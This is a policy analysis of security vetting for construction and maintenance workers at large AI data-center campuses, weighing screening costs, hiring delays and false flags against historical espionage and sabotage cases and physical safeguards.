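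In an essay, the Institute for Progress proposes that CISA and DCSA, the federal cybersecurity and clearance agencies, develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. It acknowledges that this may require exceptions to employment law and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

The nuclear precedent supports the proposal only in part, because plants that use FBI records also answer to a regulator and must let refused workers appeal. The essay doesn't name the laws that would need exceptions or propose similar rights for AI staff. Without those rights, AI companies would get the same access to records as nuclear plants but have fewer obligations.

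The institute's longer-term plan would avoid some of these problems. The government would own a few highly secure data centers and run them through partnerships with companies, as it does with its national laboratories. An agency would have a much stronger basis for vetting the staff, because they would be working on the government's behalf. The plan would do little for private campuses like Abilene.

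Gekker and colleagues suggest two ways to extend government vetting to private AI companies. One is to give security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles. The other is to use some parts of the clearance process, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. The second seems better suited to server technicians, who may not need classified information but can touch the hardware.

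The consulted experts ranked enhanced vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness, a measure that weighs importance against effort and what others are already doing. The argument for it rests partly on North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs, and on a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Both examples show that insiders are a threat, but neither involved tradespeople or data center maintenance staff.

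RAND also expects that strong protection will need government help. In its work on protecting AI know-how, it concludes that the top two of five protection levels could require intensive vetting and limits on staff travel and communication. It adds that some of these measures might take years to prepare.

### Slower repairs and slower hiring

Critics of strict vetting worry mainly about speed. Gekker and colleagues warn that excessive restrictions can slow research, put off talented applicants and leave too much depending on a few people. A site can also depend on too few people. If only two people on a night shift have SenL-5 and one calls in sick, nobody can enter the hall until a replacement arrives.

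Vetting would also slow hiring. If a campus with 300 technicians replaced a fifth of them each year and took two months to vet each newcomer, about ten would be waiting at any time. The draft allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds other safeguards, so they could start work under escort, but escorting them would take up experienced staff's time.

Strict rules could also limit innovation and favor large companies over small ones, according to a RAND report on AI security policy. A company with one hall still needs two SenL-5 people on every shift, while a company with ten can move them between halls. The Institute for Progress adds that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't falls behind them. Requiring the same of all frontier developers would reduce that disadvantage, but it wouldn't speed up the repairs.

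Applying the strictest rules to fewer buildings can limit the delays. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes specialized sites that run finished models with fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for most uses.

Even in a Red Zone, many repairs can wait. A failed server in a hall of thousands can often stay switched off until two authorized people are due to go in. But a coolant leak can't wait, so a company would want some of its plumbers and electricians to have SenL-5 as well, and at least two of them on call every night.

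## How many people must be vetted, and what do cost and labour shortages allow?

An owner can use the average headcount on site, the length of the project and the average time each person stays to estimate how many construction workers it would have to vet.

People screened = average headcount × project length ÷ average stay

Take a very large campus and assume that:

- 5,000 people are on site on average
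- construction lasts 30 months
- each person stays six months
- every new arrival needs a new check, and everyone passes.

The crew then turns over five times, so the owner has to vet 25,000 people, or about 830 a month.

The number of people waiting for a result at any time is the number who arrive each month multiplied by the months a check takes. If a check takes two weeks, about 380 people are waiting. If it takes three months, 2,500 are waiting, which is half the workforce. If it takes 197 days, the average wait for contractors' staff seeking a Secret clearance, about 5,400 would be waiting, which is more than the entire workforce.

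Checking 25,000 people would cost $3.1 million at the price of the port worker's card ($124 each) and about $138 million at the price of a Top Secret investigation (about $5,500 each).

Vetting the permanent staff is a much smaller job. Oracle expects more than 1,600 people to work at the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas. Vetting them at $5,500 each would cost about $9 million, and if a fifth left every year, the owner would need to vet about 320 replacements. There is also more time to vet permanent staff. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, Oracle expects to start hiring them in 2027, according to Pitcock, more than a year after construction began.

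### Testing the assumptions

The six-month stay is the least certain assumption. *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene*, a post by an Oracle executive (Souders, 2026), reports nearly 20 million hours of work at the first Abilene campus by late June 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to the end of May 2024. If people worked 60-hour weeks, that is about 77,000 person-months, or an average crew of around 3,100 over 25 months. This average is less than half the 7,000 people who came daily near the peak.

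Souders also mentions "up to 9,000 workers onsite to date". If that means everyone who ever worked there, the average stay was about eight and a half months. But if turnover was as high as at Project Jupiter, nearly 20,000 people worked there and stayed less than four months on average. The 25,000 people in the example would rise to 37,500 with a four-month stay and fall to about 17,600 with an eight-and-a-half-month stay.

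The early figures from Jupiter suggest very short stays. Workers there had logged just over 2 million hours by the end of July 2026, according to Pitcock. That averages about 340 hours for each of the nearly 6,000 people who had worked on the site by the end of June, or less than six weeks at 60 hours a week. Many had only just arrived, so the final average will be longer. The 600 people reported as joining in July almost exactly match that month's growth in the crew, which suggests that Oracle subtracted those who left, so probably more than 600 needed a badge.

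An average crew of 5,000 is too high for most sites. ThinkSet's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), a consultancy's article, puts the peak at 1,500 to 3,000 workers for many large projects and up to 4,000 for bigger ones. Oracle expects 5,000 construction workers in Shackelford County. If that is the peak and the average is half that, about 16,000 people would work on the site in the 39 months between land clearing and the opening of the last building. The costs in the example are therefore somewhat high, even for an AI megasite.

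### Fees and delay

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects a capital cost of $53 billion for that campus, most of it probably for chips. Deep checks on 25,000 construction workers would cost $125 million, adding about 0.25% to the total. Basic checks at $100 each would add about 0.005%. The owner can easily afford either, unless the checks slow construction.

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in the United States. A three-month delay reduced the project's lifetime value by $178 million, or about $59 million a month, mainly because revenue arrived later. The Shackelford campus should have 1,400 megawatts of computing equipment. If losses grow in proportion to size, which is a big assumption, delaying the whole campus by a month would cost about $830 million.

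Other estimates of the cost of delay vary widely. Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* cites $14.2 million a month for a 60-megawatt site. *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, from the newsletter occamedge, separates the rent a developer loses from the much larger sum customers would have paid for the AI services.

| What the estimate counts | A month's delay at 1,400 megawatts | Days of delay that cost $125 million |
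|---|---|---|
| Lifetime value of the project (Phillips-Robins and colleagues) | $830 million | 5 |
| Cost of delay, scaled up from 60 megawatts (Data Center Frontier) | $330 million | 11 to 12 |
| Developer's rent (occamedge) | $210 million | 18 |
| Sales of AI services (occamedge) | $1 billion to $1.3 billion | 3 to 4 |

Even on the lowest estimate, less than three weeks of delay would cost as much as deep checks on everyone. On the Carnegie figures, a three-month delay would cost about $2.5 billion, or 20 times as much as the checks.

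Slow vetting could delay the campus by leaving jobs empty. If the campus needs a fixed amount of labour, a smaller crew would take proportionately longer to finish it. Leaving 25 of the 5,000 jobs empty throughout would then delay completion by between four and five days. At $830 million per month of delay, that would cost as much as all the vetting fees.

This comparison probably overstates the cost of slow hiring. A late crew is more likely to hold up one building than all ten, and each building at Shackelford has only 140 megawatts, so delaying one by a month would cost about $83 million. Electricians also can't finish a hall until the transformers arrive. In a 2026 survey of contractors, 29% blamed late or scarce electrical equipment for project delays, though 42% blamed a shortage of workers. When the site is waiting for equipment or a grid connection, an extra two weeks of vetting may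 cost nothing.

Contractors can also avoid delays by starting checks early. For a three-month check, they have to find each worker three months before the job starts and keep her interested until then. Paying her to wait, at $35 an hour and 40 hours a week, would cost about $18,200. Doing this for all 25,000 workers would cost $455 million, nearly four times the fees. With a two-week check, it would cost $70 million.

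### The shortage of workers

How long a worker will wait without pay depends on her other options. US construction employers had 259,000 unfilled jobs at the end of October 2026, which was 3% of all construction jobs and 32% more openings than a year earlier (Phillips, *Construction’s labor market turnover sped up in October*, 2026). Unemployment among construction workers was 3.6% that month, compared with 4.1% across all industries (Contractor, *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October*, 2026).

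The labour shortage is uneven because homebuilding is weak. In August, construction companies laid off 99,000 people, the fewest in any month since records began in 2000. In Glass Magazine's *Construction Layoffs Fall to All-Time Low in August* (2026), the chief economist of Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, attributes the pattern to slow residential work and a data center boom that has made some skilled trades scarce. The group estimated that the industry needed 349,000 more workers in 2026.

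Electricians are the hardest to find. AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) reports that 81% of firms with openings for electricians had trouble filling them. The Associated General Contractors and a training organization ran the survey, which received 1,830 responses. Texas has about 71,000 electricians, according to The Texas Tribune. Rosendin's 1,800 craft workers at Abilene, many from other states, equal about 2.5% of that number.

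Data centers are winning the competition for these workers. Around Abilene, they pay electricians $35 an hour plus overtime and living expenses, while one local contractor told The Texas Tribune that he could afford only $20 and had lost five people to them. An owner that pays this well can probably turn away more applicants than a homebuilder, but it has no such advantage over another data center that pays the same and vets less strictly.

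Crews that travel are also harder to check. Oracle identified 404 of the 2,105 workers at Project Jupiter on 30 June 2026 as New Mexico residents, according to a company email in Searchlight New Mexico's *Project Jupiter site work continues despite high court’s pause on permits*. The company couldn't match about 1,600 records to a ZIP code, so the number of residents may be higher. A screening firm would need those workers' addresses before it could start, though the contractors may have had better records.

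### Immigrant workers and the effect of raids

ConstructConnect, citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts immigrants at just over 28% of the construction workforce. *America is suffering a shortage of construction workers* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the contractors' association's estimate of 35%. Immigration enforcement has made some of these workers harder to hire.

*Labor Market Impacts of ICE Activity in Trump 2.0* (Cox and East, 2026) compares areas where immigration arrests jumped in 2025 with areas where they didn't. In the hardest-hit areas, employment fell by 4% among likely undocumented immigrants who stayed in the country and worked in sectors such as construction and farming. For construction alone, Rogelberg gives a drop of 7.5%. Cox and East had no data on immigration status, so they counted foreign-born people with no more than a high school education as likely undocumented.

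US-born workers did not fill the gap. In a revised summary, Cox and East report that the number of US-born men at work also fell, partly because the two groups' jobs depend on each other. With fewer laborers, for example, a site needs fewer electricians and managers.

Cox and East estimate that undocumented workers make up 16.3% of the construction workforce. If a crew of 5,000 had the same share, a 7.5% drop among those workers would remove about 60 people. Leaving just 25 jobs empty would cost as much as all the vetting fees. Large union contractors probably employ fewer undocumented workers, so the loss at an AI megasite would be smaller.

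In the AGC survey, 71% of contractors said that enforcement had not affected them in the past six months, while 12% said workers had left or stayed away because of real or rumored raids. The share affected may be higher in Texas. The organizer of another survey of contractors, from late 2025, told the Dallas Fed that 41% of respondents there reported direct or indirect effects.

Fear of raids can also keep workers away from distant sites. Rogelberg describes a recreation center project in Mobile, Alabama, where half the workers stopped coming after a raid nearly 230 miles away in Florida. The superintendent expected a three-week delay costing $84,000, or $4,000 a day. On the Carnegie figures, a day's delay to the whole Shackelford campus would cost about $27 million. If an AI owner sent its workers' names to a federal agency for vetting, some might leave out of similar fear, including people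 who are legally allowed to work.

### People who fail the check or give up

The example assumes that everyone passes. Contractors know that some applicants fail, but their surveys don't measure how many. In the AGC survey, 36% of respondents said they had trouble filling jobs because candidates lacked a credential such as a driver's license, a work permit or a clean background check, and 30% blamed failed drug tests. These are shares of firms, so a firm that lost one applicant to a drug test counts the same as one that lost fifty.

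The drug-test figures, 4.4% positive in the general workforce and 1.3% before access at nuclear plants, give a better idea of the failure rate. There is no comparable figure for construction workers who fail a criminal record check, which would depend on which offences the owner treated as disqualifying. The table therefore uses several rates, each counting both people who fail and people who give up while waiting.

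| Share who fail or give up | Checks needed to fill 25,000 places | Checks a month | Cost at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 833 | $125 million |
| 5% | 26,300 | 877 | $132 million |
| 10% | 27,800 | 926 | $139 million |
| 20% | 31,250 | 1,042 | $156 million |

The extra fees are small, but losing applicants late in the process could be costly. If 10% dropped out and contractors had no replacements ready, about 83 jobs a month would need a new candidate. Around 40 jobs would be empty at any time with a two-week check, and 250 with a three-month check. Contractors could avoid these vacancies by screening more people than they needed, if they could find them. If they couldn't replace the missing 10% at all, an average crew of 4,500 would take more than three extra months to do the same work, at a cost of about $2.8 billion.

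Many workers who pass don't stay long enough to justify an expensive check. In the AGC survey, 42% of respondents said new hires failed to show up or quit soon after starting, down from 48% the year before, according to NCCER's *92 percent of construction firms struggling to hire workers* (2025). An owner could save money by running a basic check on everyone and starting a deeper one only after a worker has been on site for a few weeks, as long as the worker stays away from anything sensitive until the deeper check is finished.

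### Three ways to shorten the queue

Owners could reduce the number of deep checks by accepting earlier approvals, limiting the checks to workers near live equipment, or persuading people to stay longer. The table applies each change separately to the original example.

| | Deep checks | Deep checks a month | Waiting, if a check takes three months | Total fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets a deep check | 25,000 | 833 | 2,500 | $125 million |
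| Half arrive with a valid approval | 12,500 | 417 | 1,250 | $62.5 million |
| Only workers near live equipment | 1,250 | 83 | 250 | $8.6 million |
| Average stay rises to 12 months | 12,500 | 417 | 1,250 | $62.5 million |

The third row assumes that a tenth of the crew, or 500 people, works near live equipment during the last 15 months, and that everyone else gets a $100 background check.

### Approvals that move with the worker

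Nuclear plants already let workers who were recently employed at another plant skip much of the vetting. If the owners of AI megasites did the same, a pipefitter who works on five campuses in 30 months would need one full check instead of five.

Neither the building trades unions nor the main contractors' associations appear to have taken a public position on portable security approvals, but their views on electricians' licenses are a rough guide. Texas now makes it easier for electricians licensed in Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to work there, and a political director for the electricians' union in Austin told The Texas Tribune that such licensing agreements should help bring in experienced people. Unions that send members from site to site would probably welcome a portable approval too, if members could challenge a refusal.

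Contractors have more mixed interests, because a portable approval would help them fill jobs quickly but would also help their workers leave for a rival. Among firms that reported on how data centers had affected their workforce, 30% told AGC that turnover had increased. If portable approvals raised turnover further, some of the saving would disappear. For example, if half of all arrivals had an approval but the average stay fell from six months to four, the owner would still need 18,750 deep checks.

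### Deep checks only near live equipment

Limiting deep checks to workers near live equipment saves by far the most, and the construction schedule makes it practical. Epoch AI expects the first building at Shackelford to open in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028. In the 15 months between, some crews would work near running servers while others built halls that had none.

An electrician could work in an empty hall while she waited for the result of a deep check, then move to a live hall. The wait would cost the project very little if her employer knew three months ahead whom it would need there. But foremen couldn't send just anyone to fix a problem in a live hall, so the owner would need to approve more people than it expected to use. Even if it checked twice as many, total fees would be only about $15 million.

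Contractors would probably prefer this to deep checks on everyone, since they already struggle to fill jobs. Unions also have an interest in keeping construction moving. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports that they have opposed a proposed moratorium on data centers in Maine and new energy requirements in Illinois. But a union might still object to a vetting rule if a member who failed the deep check lost her job altogether, when she could have kept working in an empty hall.

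### Keeping workers longer

Doubling the average stay would halve the number of people to vet and let supervisors get to know their crews better. Longer stays are hard to arrange because construction needs different trades at different stages. A concrete crew, for example, has little reason to stay once the foundations are finished.

On a campus with many buildings, a crew that finishes wiring one hall could move to the next. The planned completion dates at Shackelford run from February 2027 to May 2028, with gaps of up to about five months between buildings. To keep crews on site, the owner would have to give contractors enough continuous work and might have to pay people to stay. An extra $5 an hour for 5,000 people working 60-hour weeks would cost about $195 million over 30 months. That is three times what the owner would save in deep-check fees, but less than the cost of eight days' delay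 based on the Carnegie figures.

Long hours may also drive people away. Scott Durbin, an electrician who helped found a group of rank-and-file union members, told Chow that 60-hour weeks are now common on data center jobs and accused contractors of pushing workers harder. In the AGC survey, firms most often blamed early departures on workers' mistaken expectations, then the job's physical demands, then travel or schedules. Many contractors have responded with regular check-ins and mentors.

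Unions say their training and agreements provide reliable crews. Besides the agreement at the Stargate campus in Michigan, national unions have negotiated one for Project Blue, a data center campus in Arizona, according to Levy. North America's Building Trades Unions, an umbrella group, had record numbers of members and apprentices in 2025. Google has given $10 million to a union-backed program that trains electricians, and expects the program to expand the supply of new workers by 70%.

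A labour agreement may help with vetting mainly because the union and its training school know an apprentice for years, while an ordinary background check on a 20-year-old has very little history to search. The agreement doesn't by itself keep the same people on a site, since a union can replace one member with another. Owners would still need another arrangement for non-union crews. A spokesperson for the contractors' association told Levy that data center construction is probably about one-third union, like other commercial building, though Google says most of the labour on its own sites is unionized.

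Many contractors would resist a rule that favored union labour. In the AGC survey, 56% of firms that described their labour arrangements said they always or mainly hired without a union agreement, compared with 30% that mainly used union labour. The association wants more public money for training and a temporary visa for construction workers. It would also allow foreign workers already in the industry to stay, subject to "appropriate screening requirements".

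Meta has chosen to train workers itself, through a program that offers free trades training and guaranteed jobs on data center projects, starting in Indiana, Louisiana, Ohio and Texas (Loria, 2026, *Meta earmarks $115M for workforce academy to support data center construction*). Oracle plans a paid 12-week course for data center technicians in 2027, according to Pitcock. The course is about as long as the three-month check in the example, so Oracle could vet trainees during it and have a result before they first entered a live hall.

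## Does vetting find the people who would do harm?

Vetting 25,000 construction workers would probably catch few of the people who intend serious harm, and it would flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose that 5 of the 25,000 intend harm, and that a check flags 40% of such people and 5% of everyone else. It would find two of the five and wrongly flag about 1,250 other workers, so more than 99.8% of the people flagged would be harmless.

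Passing the check is also weak evidence that a worker intends no harm. The share of workers who intend harm is one in 5,000 before the check and still about one in 7,900 among those who pass.

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how many builders intend harm or how well a given check detects those who do. The table shows how the result changes with each input.

| | Dangerous people found | Harmless people flagged | Harmless people flagged for each dangerous one found |
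|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 of 5 | 1,250 | 625 |
| Only one worker intends harm | 0.4 of 1, on average | 1,250 | 3,125 |
| 50 workers intend harm | 20 of 50 | 1,250 | 62 |
| Check flags 80% of dangerous people | 4 of 5 | 1,250 | 312 |
| Check flags 1% of harmless people | 2 of 5 | 250 | 125 |
| Stricter check flags 80% and 15% | 4 of 5 | 3,750 | 940 |

The last row probably shows the most realistic way to catch more people. An owner who lowers the threshold for suspicion finds more of the dangerous workers, but also flags many more workers who are not dangerous.

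Five may be too high for spies. Taylor and Snow (2010) estimate that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information commit treason. At that rate, four crews of 25,000 would have about one spy among them. But the estimate covers people the government had already vetted, and it can't include spies who were never caught. A basic check is more likely to catch ordinary thieves, who are surely more common.

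Investigators could look into each flagged worker before the site decides whether to refuse them. At ten hours per worker, this would take about 12,500 hours, or six people working full time for a year. If the investigators cleared nine-tenths of the harmless workers, about 125 would still lose the job by mistake.

### Most known spies had passed a check

The best evidence on who becomes a spy comes from Americans who were already in trusted jobs. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, used mainly public sources to study 209 people who spied or tried to. Of these, 138 held a security clearance when they began, so the government had investigated them and judged them eligible. Another 62 had no clearance at the time, though some of them had an accomplice with access or relied on what they remembered from an earlier job. The status of the other nine is unknown.

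The sample has few tradespeople and laborers, but it includes a laborer who also worked as an escort and someone who took menial jobs that let them observe military installations.

A check at hiring can't find an intention that a worker forms later. Most known insiders turned after they were hired, according to Martin and Mercer (2025) in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security can teach people who manage AI systems. Deliberate infiltration is less common. In *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) studied 83 people convicted of offenses that involved taking material from the US Defense Department. They also note that people rarely join an organization meaning to harm it.

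However, this evidence leaves out anyone whom investigators turned away at the start, and any infiltrator who was never caught. In 2005, the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Agencies Fear Some Applicants Are Terrorists* reported that US intelligence agencies were worried about infiltrators among their applicants. Infiltration may also be more attractive on a construction site than in an office, because a spy may need only a two-week job to plant a device, but years in an intelligence agency to reach anything valuable.

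Jaros and colleagues also compared the 83 offenders' conduct before arrest with 75 factors that can disqualify someone from a clearance. The most common matches involved foreign ties, a preference for another country, personal conduct and mishandling protected information. Money problems, drinking and drug use were among the least common, so a commercial background check and a drug test would miss most of what these offenders had in common. But clearance investigators look for debts and drug use, so they may already have kept out many people with those problems.

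By contrast, Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, which draws on an older database, reports that more than 42% of 148 American spies were known to have abused drugs or alcohol. Abuse was more common among those caught before they passed anything on, so drug tests may be best at finding the least competent spies.

### Sabotage often follows a grievance

Saboteurs, too, often turn against their employer after being hired. The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University, studied 49 cases of computer sabotage in critical industries. Most of the saboteurs were former employees who acted at least partly out of revenge, and their employers had given them privileged access when they were hired (*Secret Service and CERT Release Report Analyzing Acts of Insider Sabotage*). Bad events at work triggered most of the attacks (PropertyCasualty360, 2005).

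In April 2007, a contractor's computer administrator cut the power at the data center of California's electricity grid operator after a dispute with his employer. He had already lost his computer access, but his badge still opened the door. Canceling the badge would have done more to prevent this than a deeper background check, which could not have predicted the dispute.

Britain's NPSA warns that recruiting insiders has become an attractive way for hostile groups to get into data centers, though its guidance for owners doesn't describe any cases.

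Research on whether criminal records predict misconduct at work is thin, and its results are mixed. US military recruits admitted despite felony records were promoted faster than other recruits and were no more likely to leave for bad conduct. In call centers, sales staff with records lost their jobs for misconduct more often than their colleagues, but customer service staff did not. The employers had chosen to hire these people, so the applicants with records whom they rejected might have done worse. None of this research measured sabotage or espionage, which are too rare to show up in ordinary employment data. Martin and Mercer say that many established personnel security practices rest on limited evidence.

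### Sharif Mobley

Sharif Mobley, an American laborer, worked at six US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, mostly during refueling outages. In March 2010, Yemeni authorities arrested him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. PSEG Nuclear, which runs the New Jersey site where he spent most of that time, said he had passed the required federal background checks as recently as 2008.

The checks on Mobley may have missed nothing, because his views may have changed after the screening. NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010) reports that NRC managers knew of no evidence that he had been radicalized before his last job in New Jersey. He could enter the plants without an escort, but he had no access to their computer systems or protected security information. ABC7 Chicago's *Al-Qaida suspect from NJ worked at 6 nuke plants* reports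 that nobody accused him of trying to attack a plant.

Mobley's co-workers knew things about him that the background checks had not found. The industry's investigation found that he had called them brothers in the union, but told them to "look out" if a holy war came. He also had an image of a mushroom cloud on his computer. An employee who had known him since 2002 knew about this but mentioned it only after the arrest.

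Everyone with unescorted access had to take training in behavioral observation, but NRC inspectors told the auditors that the training was essentially about recognizing drug and alcohol abuse. It covered signs such as yawning, shaky hands and temper outbursts. A co-worker who knew all of these signs might still not have realized that a threat about a holy war was worth reporting.

Mobley had also said that Islam was the only true faith. Many religious people believe the same of their own religion, so a rule treating this as a warning sign would mostly flag harmless Muslims. The remark about a holy war was a much better reason to talk to a supervisor.

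The auditors also found weaknesses in the background check. The questionnaire didn't ask about foreign travel, and many former employers would confirm only dates of employment because they feared lawsuits. After the arrest, the NRC reviewed the access process and its own work with the FBI's watchlist center. The auditors recommended that the NRC get direct access to the industry's shared database of workers. Their other two recommendations are blacked out in the public version.

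### Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, someone deliberately damaged the turbine of Doel 4, a nuclear reactor in Belgium. Within a week, the regulator suspected a worker, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). The reactor was out of service for more than four months, and repairs cost an estimated €30 million, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*.

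Belgium's National Security Authority had vetted the plant's staff and rechecked them every five years. Jan Bens, the head of the nuclear regulator, told a parliamentary committee that the sabotage showed the limits of this system, because it can't detect someone who becomes a threat between checks. *Stand van zaken van de veiligheid van de Belgische kerncentrales* (Dierick, 2015) records the hearing.

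Bens may have been right, but nobody can confirm it without knowing who the culprit was. That person might have passed the first check while already intending harm. Prosecutors told AFP (2016) that they had not ruled out terrorism or an "act of vengeance". The Brussels Times' *The seven-year-long investigation into an attempted sabotage of the Doel* (2021) could not report a culprit.

A member of the committee said that about 60 people had access to the area. One culprit among 60 is a far better starting point for investigators than 5 among 25,000, but the plant had no cameras in key places to record who had been there.

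The changes that followed were mostly physical. The operator, Electrabel, installed more cameras and a new badge system, let fewer people into the area and required a second person to watch every operation. The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations* reports that the regulator planned stricter measures at all the country's nuclear plants. Bens also said that screening every five years needed more thought.

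The two-person rule had a cost, because it exposed more staff to radiation. Bens expected to review which operations really needed it.

### Deterrence and the duty to report

Supporters of vetting can fairly reply that it also works in ways other than finding people who would do harm. It may deter some of them from applying, it ties each worker to one identity, and it can oblige workers to report problems.

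Deterrence is hard to measure because people who stay away leave no record. The low failure rate in the nuclear industry's drug tests may be one sign of it. A fingerprint check probably also discourages people who have a criminal record or are using someone else's name, but it would do little to discourage a state's agent who has no criminal record and uses their own name. According to Fischer, 62% of the American spies whose route into espionage was known had volunteered, usually by contacting foreign representatives themselves. Neither vetting nor the risk of prison had stopped them, though both may have stopped others.

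The evidence for observation is stronger. In 32 of the 83 cases that Jaros and colleagues studied, other people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. Nearly a quarter of the offenders had told someone not involved in the crime what they were doing. *Be Aware*, an article on how spies are caught, lists four main ways: tips from friends and spouses, sources inside foreign intelligence services, routine counterintelligence monitoring, and the spies' own mistakes.

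As the Mobley case shows, people don't always report what they notice. Jaros and colleagues also found that 65 of the 83 offenders had shown at least one of ten warning signs, but they didn't compare the offenders with honest employees, so nobody can tell how many harmless people an observation program would flag. Temper outbursts, for example, are probably common on a site where people work 60 hours a week.

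Friends on a construction crew who travel between jobs may know that one of them has money trouble or has become angry at the company, but they may be reluctant to report him if that could end his career. NPSA recommends a confidential way to report concerns about anyone on a site, including contractors and managers. Such a system is more likely to work if an early report leads to a conversation or help and doesn't automatically cause the worker to lose his badge.

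Continuous vetting avoids the kind of long gap between checks that occurred at Doel. It can detect a new arrest or debt within days or weeks, but it can't detect a grudge. Looking for unexplained income may also miss many spies, since 68% of the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990 received no payment.

Alerts also take work to resolve, and most of the people in the US clearance agency's 27,000 follow-up investigations are presumably not spies. Continuous vetting is probably more useful for a technician who stays five years than for a pipefitter who stays two months, since fewer of the pipefitter's records will change while she is on site.

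### Workers excluded by mistake

A six-month job at $35 an hour and 40 hours a week pays about $36,400. If an owner refused all 1,250 harmless workers in the opening example, those workers could lose up to $45.5 million in total. The loss would be smaller when electricians can easily find other work, but it would grow if AI companies told each other whom they had refused, as nuclear plants do.

IBEW says access authorization is a key concern for the unionized nuclear workforce. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Access Authorization* explains that workers who are denied access have to take the matter up with the plant, not the regulator.

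Vetting may also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to have an arrest record, partly because of differences in policing. Suppose a group makes up a fifth of the crew, and the check flags 10% of its harmless members but only 3.75% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 5%, but this group accounts for two-fifths of the people wrongly flagged. Checks that match records by name can also make more errors for groups in which many people share a few surnames.

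Questions about foreign relatives would affect immigrants most. Fischer found that 39% of American spies had relatives who lived abroad or came from abroad, a higher share than among all cleared staff. In most of those cases, the relatives played no part in the recruitment, and most came from friendly countries. Immigrants make up at least 28% of US construction workers, and nearly all of them presumably have foreign relatives. If the owner of the example campus flagged everyone with such a relative, it would flag at least 7,000 people. At Fischer's rate, they would include about two of the five who intended harm.

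Jaros and colleagues concluded that offenders had no common demographic profile. In Herbig's study, 55% of those who began spying after 1990 were white, and the rest came from several ethnic groups. These shares partly reflect whom the authorities chose to investigate and prosecute. These figures are not a good reason for an owner to screen by race or origin, which would usually be illegal.

Mistakes can also damage security. After the sabotage at Doel, contract guards were suspended for a few days, then returned because their work had no connection to it. Bens warned that singling out staff without good reason could backfire. A worker who loses her badge because of someone else's conviction has a real grievance, and grievances motivate many cases of sabotage. Jaros and colleagues recommend teaching conflict resolution to managers who discipline staff and making sure dismissed staff can't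 get back in.

### What physical safeguards can do that vetting can't

An inspector can find a hidden device without knowing who put it there or why. A false alarm during an inspection also harms an honest worker much less than one during vetting, because someone can check a suspicious cable by opening a panel, without anyone having to lose a job.

Searches at the gate have the same advantage. The offenders Jaros and colleagues studied most often carried material out the door, usually in something ordinary such as a bag. One of them, Brian Regan, took more than 20,000 pages, using his gym bag. In 1985, a commission recommended that all bags entering or leaving military sites be subject to search. The Defense Department didn't adopt the idea, presumably because too many people pass through its buildings. Jaros and colleagues suggest random inspections instead.

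Random searches would be practical even at a site with 7,000 workers. Searching a tenth of them on the way out each day, at two minutes each, would take about 23 hours of guard time. Someone who carried something out once would have a 10% chance of being searched. Over ten trips, the chance of at least one search would rise to 65%. Guards could still miss a small storage drive, so searches work best alongside limits on what people can copy.

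Zoning, which means keeping most workers away from the most valuable areas, also makes vetting more useful. If only a twentieth of the 25,000 workers go near live equipment, the same check on that group would wrongly flag about 62 people instead of 1,250, few enough that an owner could look into each case properly. Someone who intended harm would probably try to get one of those jobs, so the check would also be more likely to find a dangerous person in that group than in the whole crew.

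Escorts and two-person rules can stop an act while it is happening, whatever the worker's record, though not if both people are involved.

Suppose the owner uses both vetting and physical safeguards. Vetting removes two of the five dangerous workers, and the safeguards stop 80% of the attempts by those who remain. On average, 0.6 attempts succeed, compared with one under safeguards alone and three under vetting alone. These figures are also illustrative, and they hold only if workers who can pass the vetting are no better than the others at getting past the safeguards. A trained agent might well be better at both.

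Physical safeguards can't stop a technician from remembering a network layout and describing it to someone after work. They also depend on guards, escorts and inspectors, who could deliberately let someone through. Vetting is one of the few ways to reduce these risks before a person starts the job, even if it misses many of the people who would do harm.
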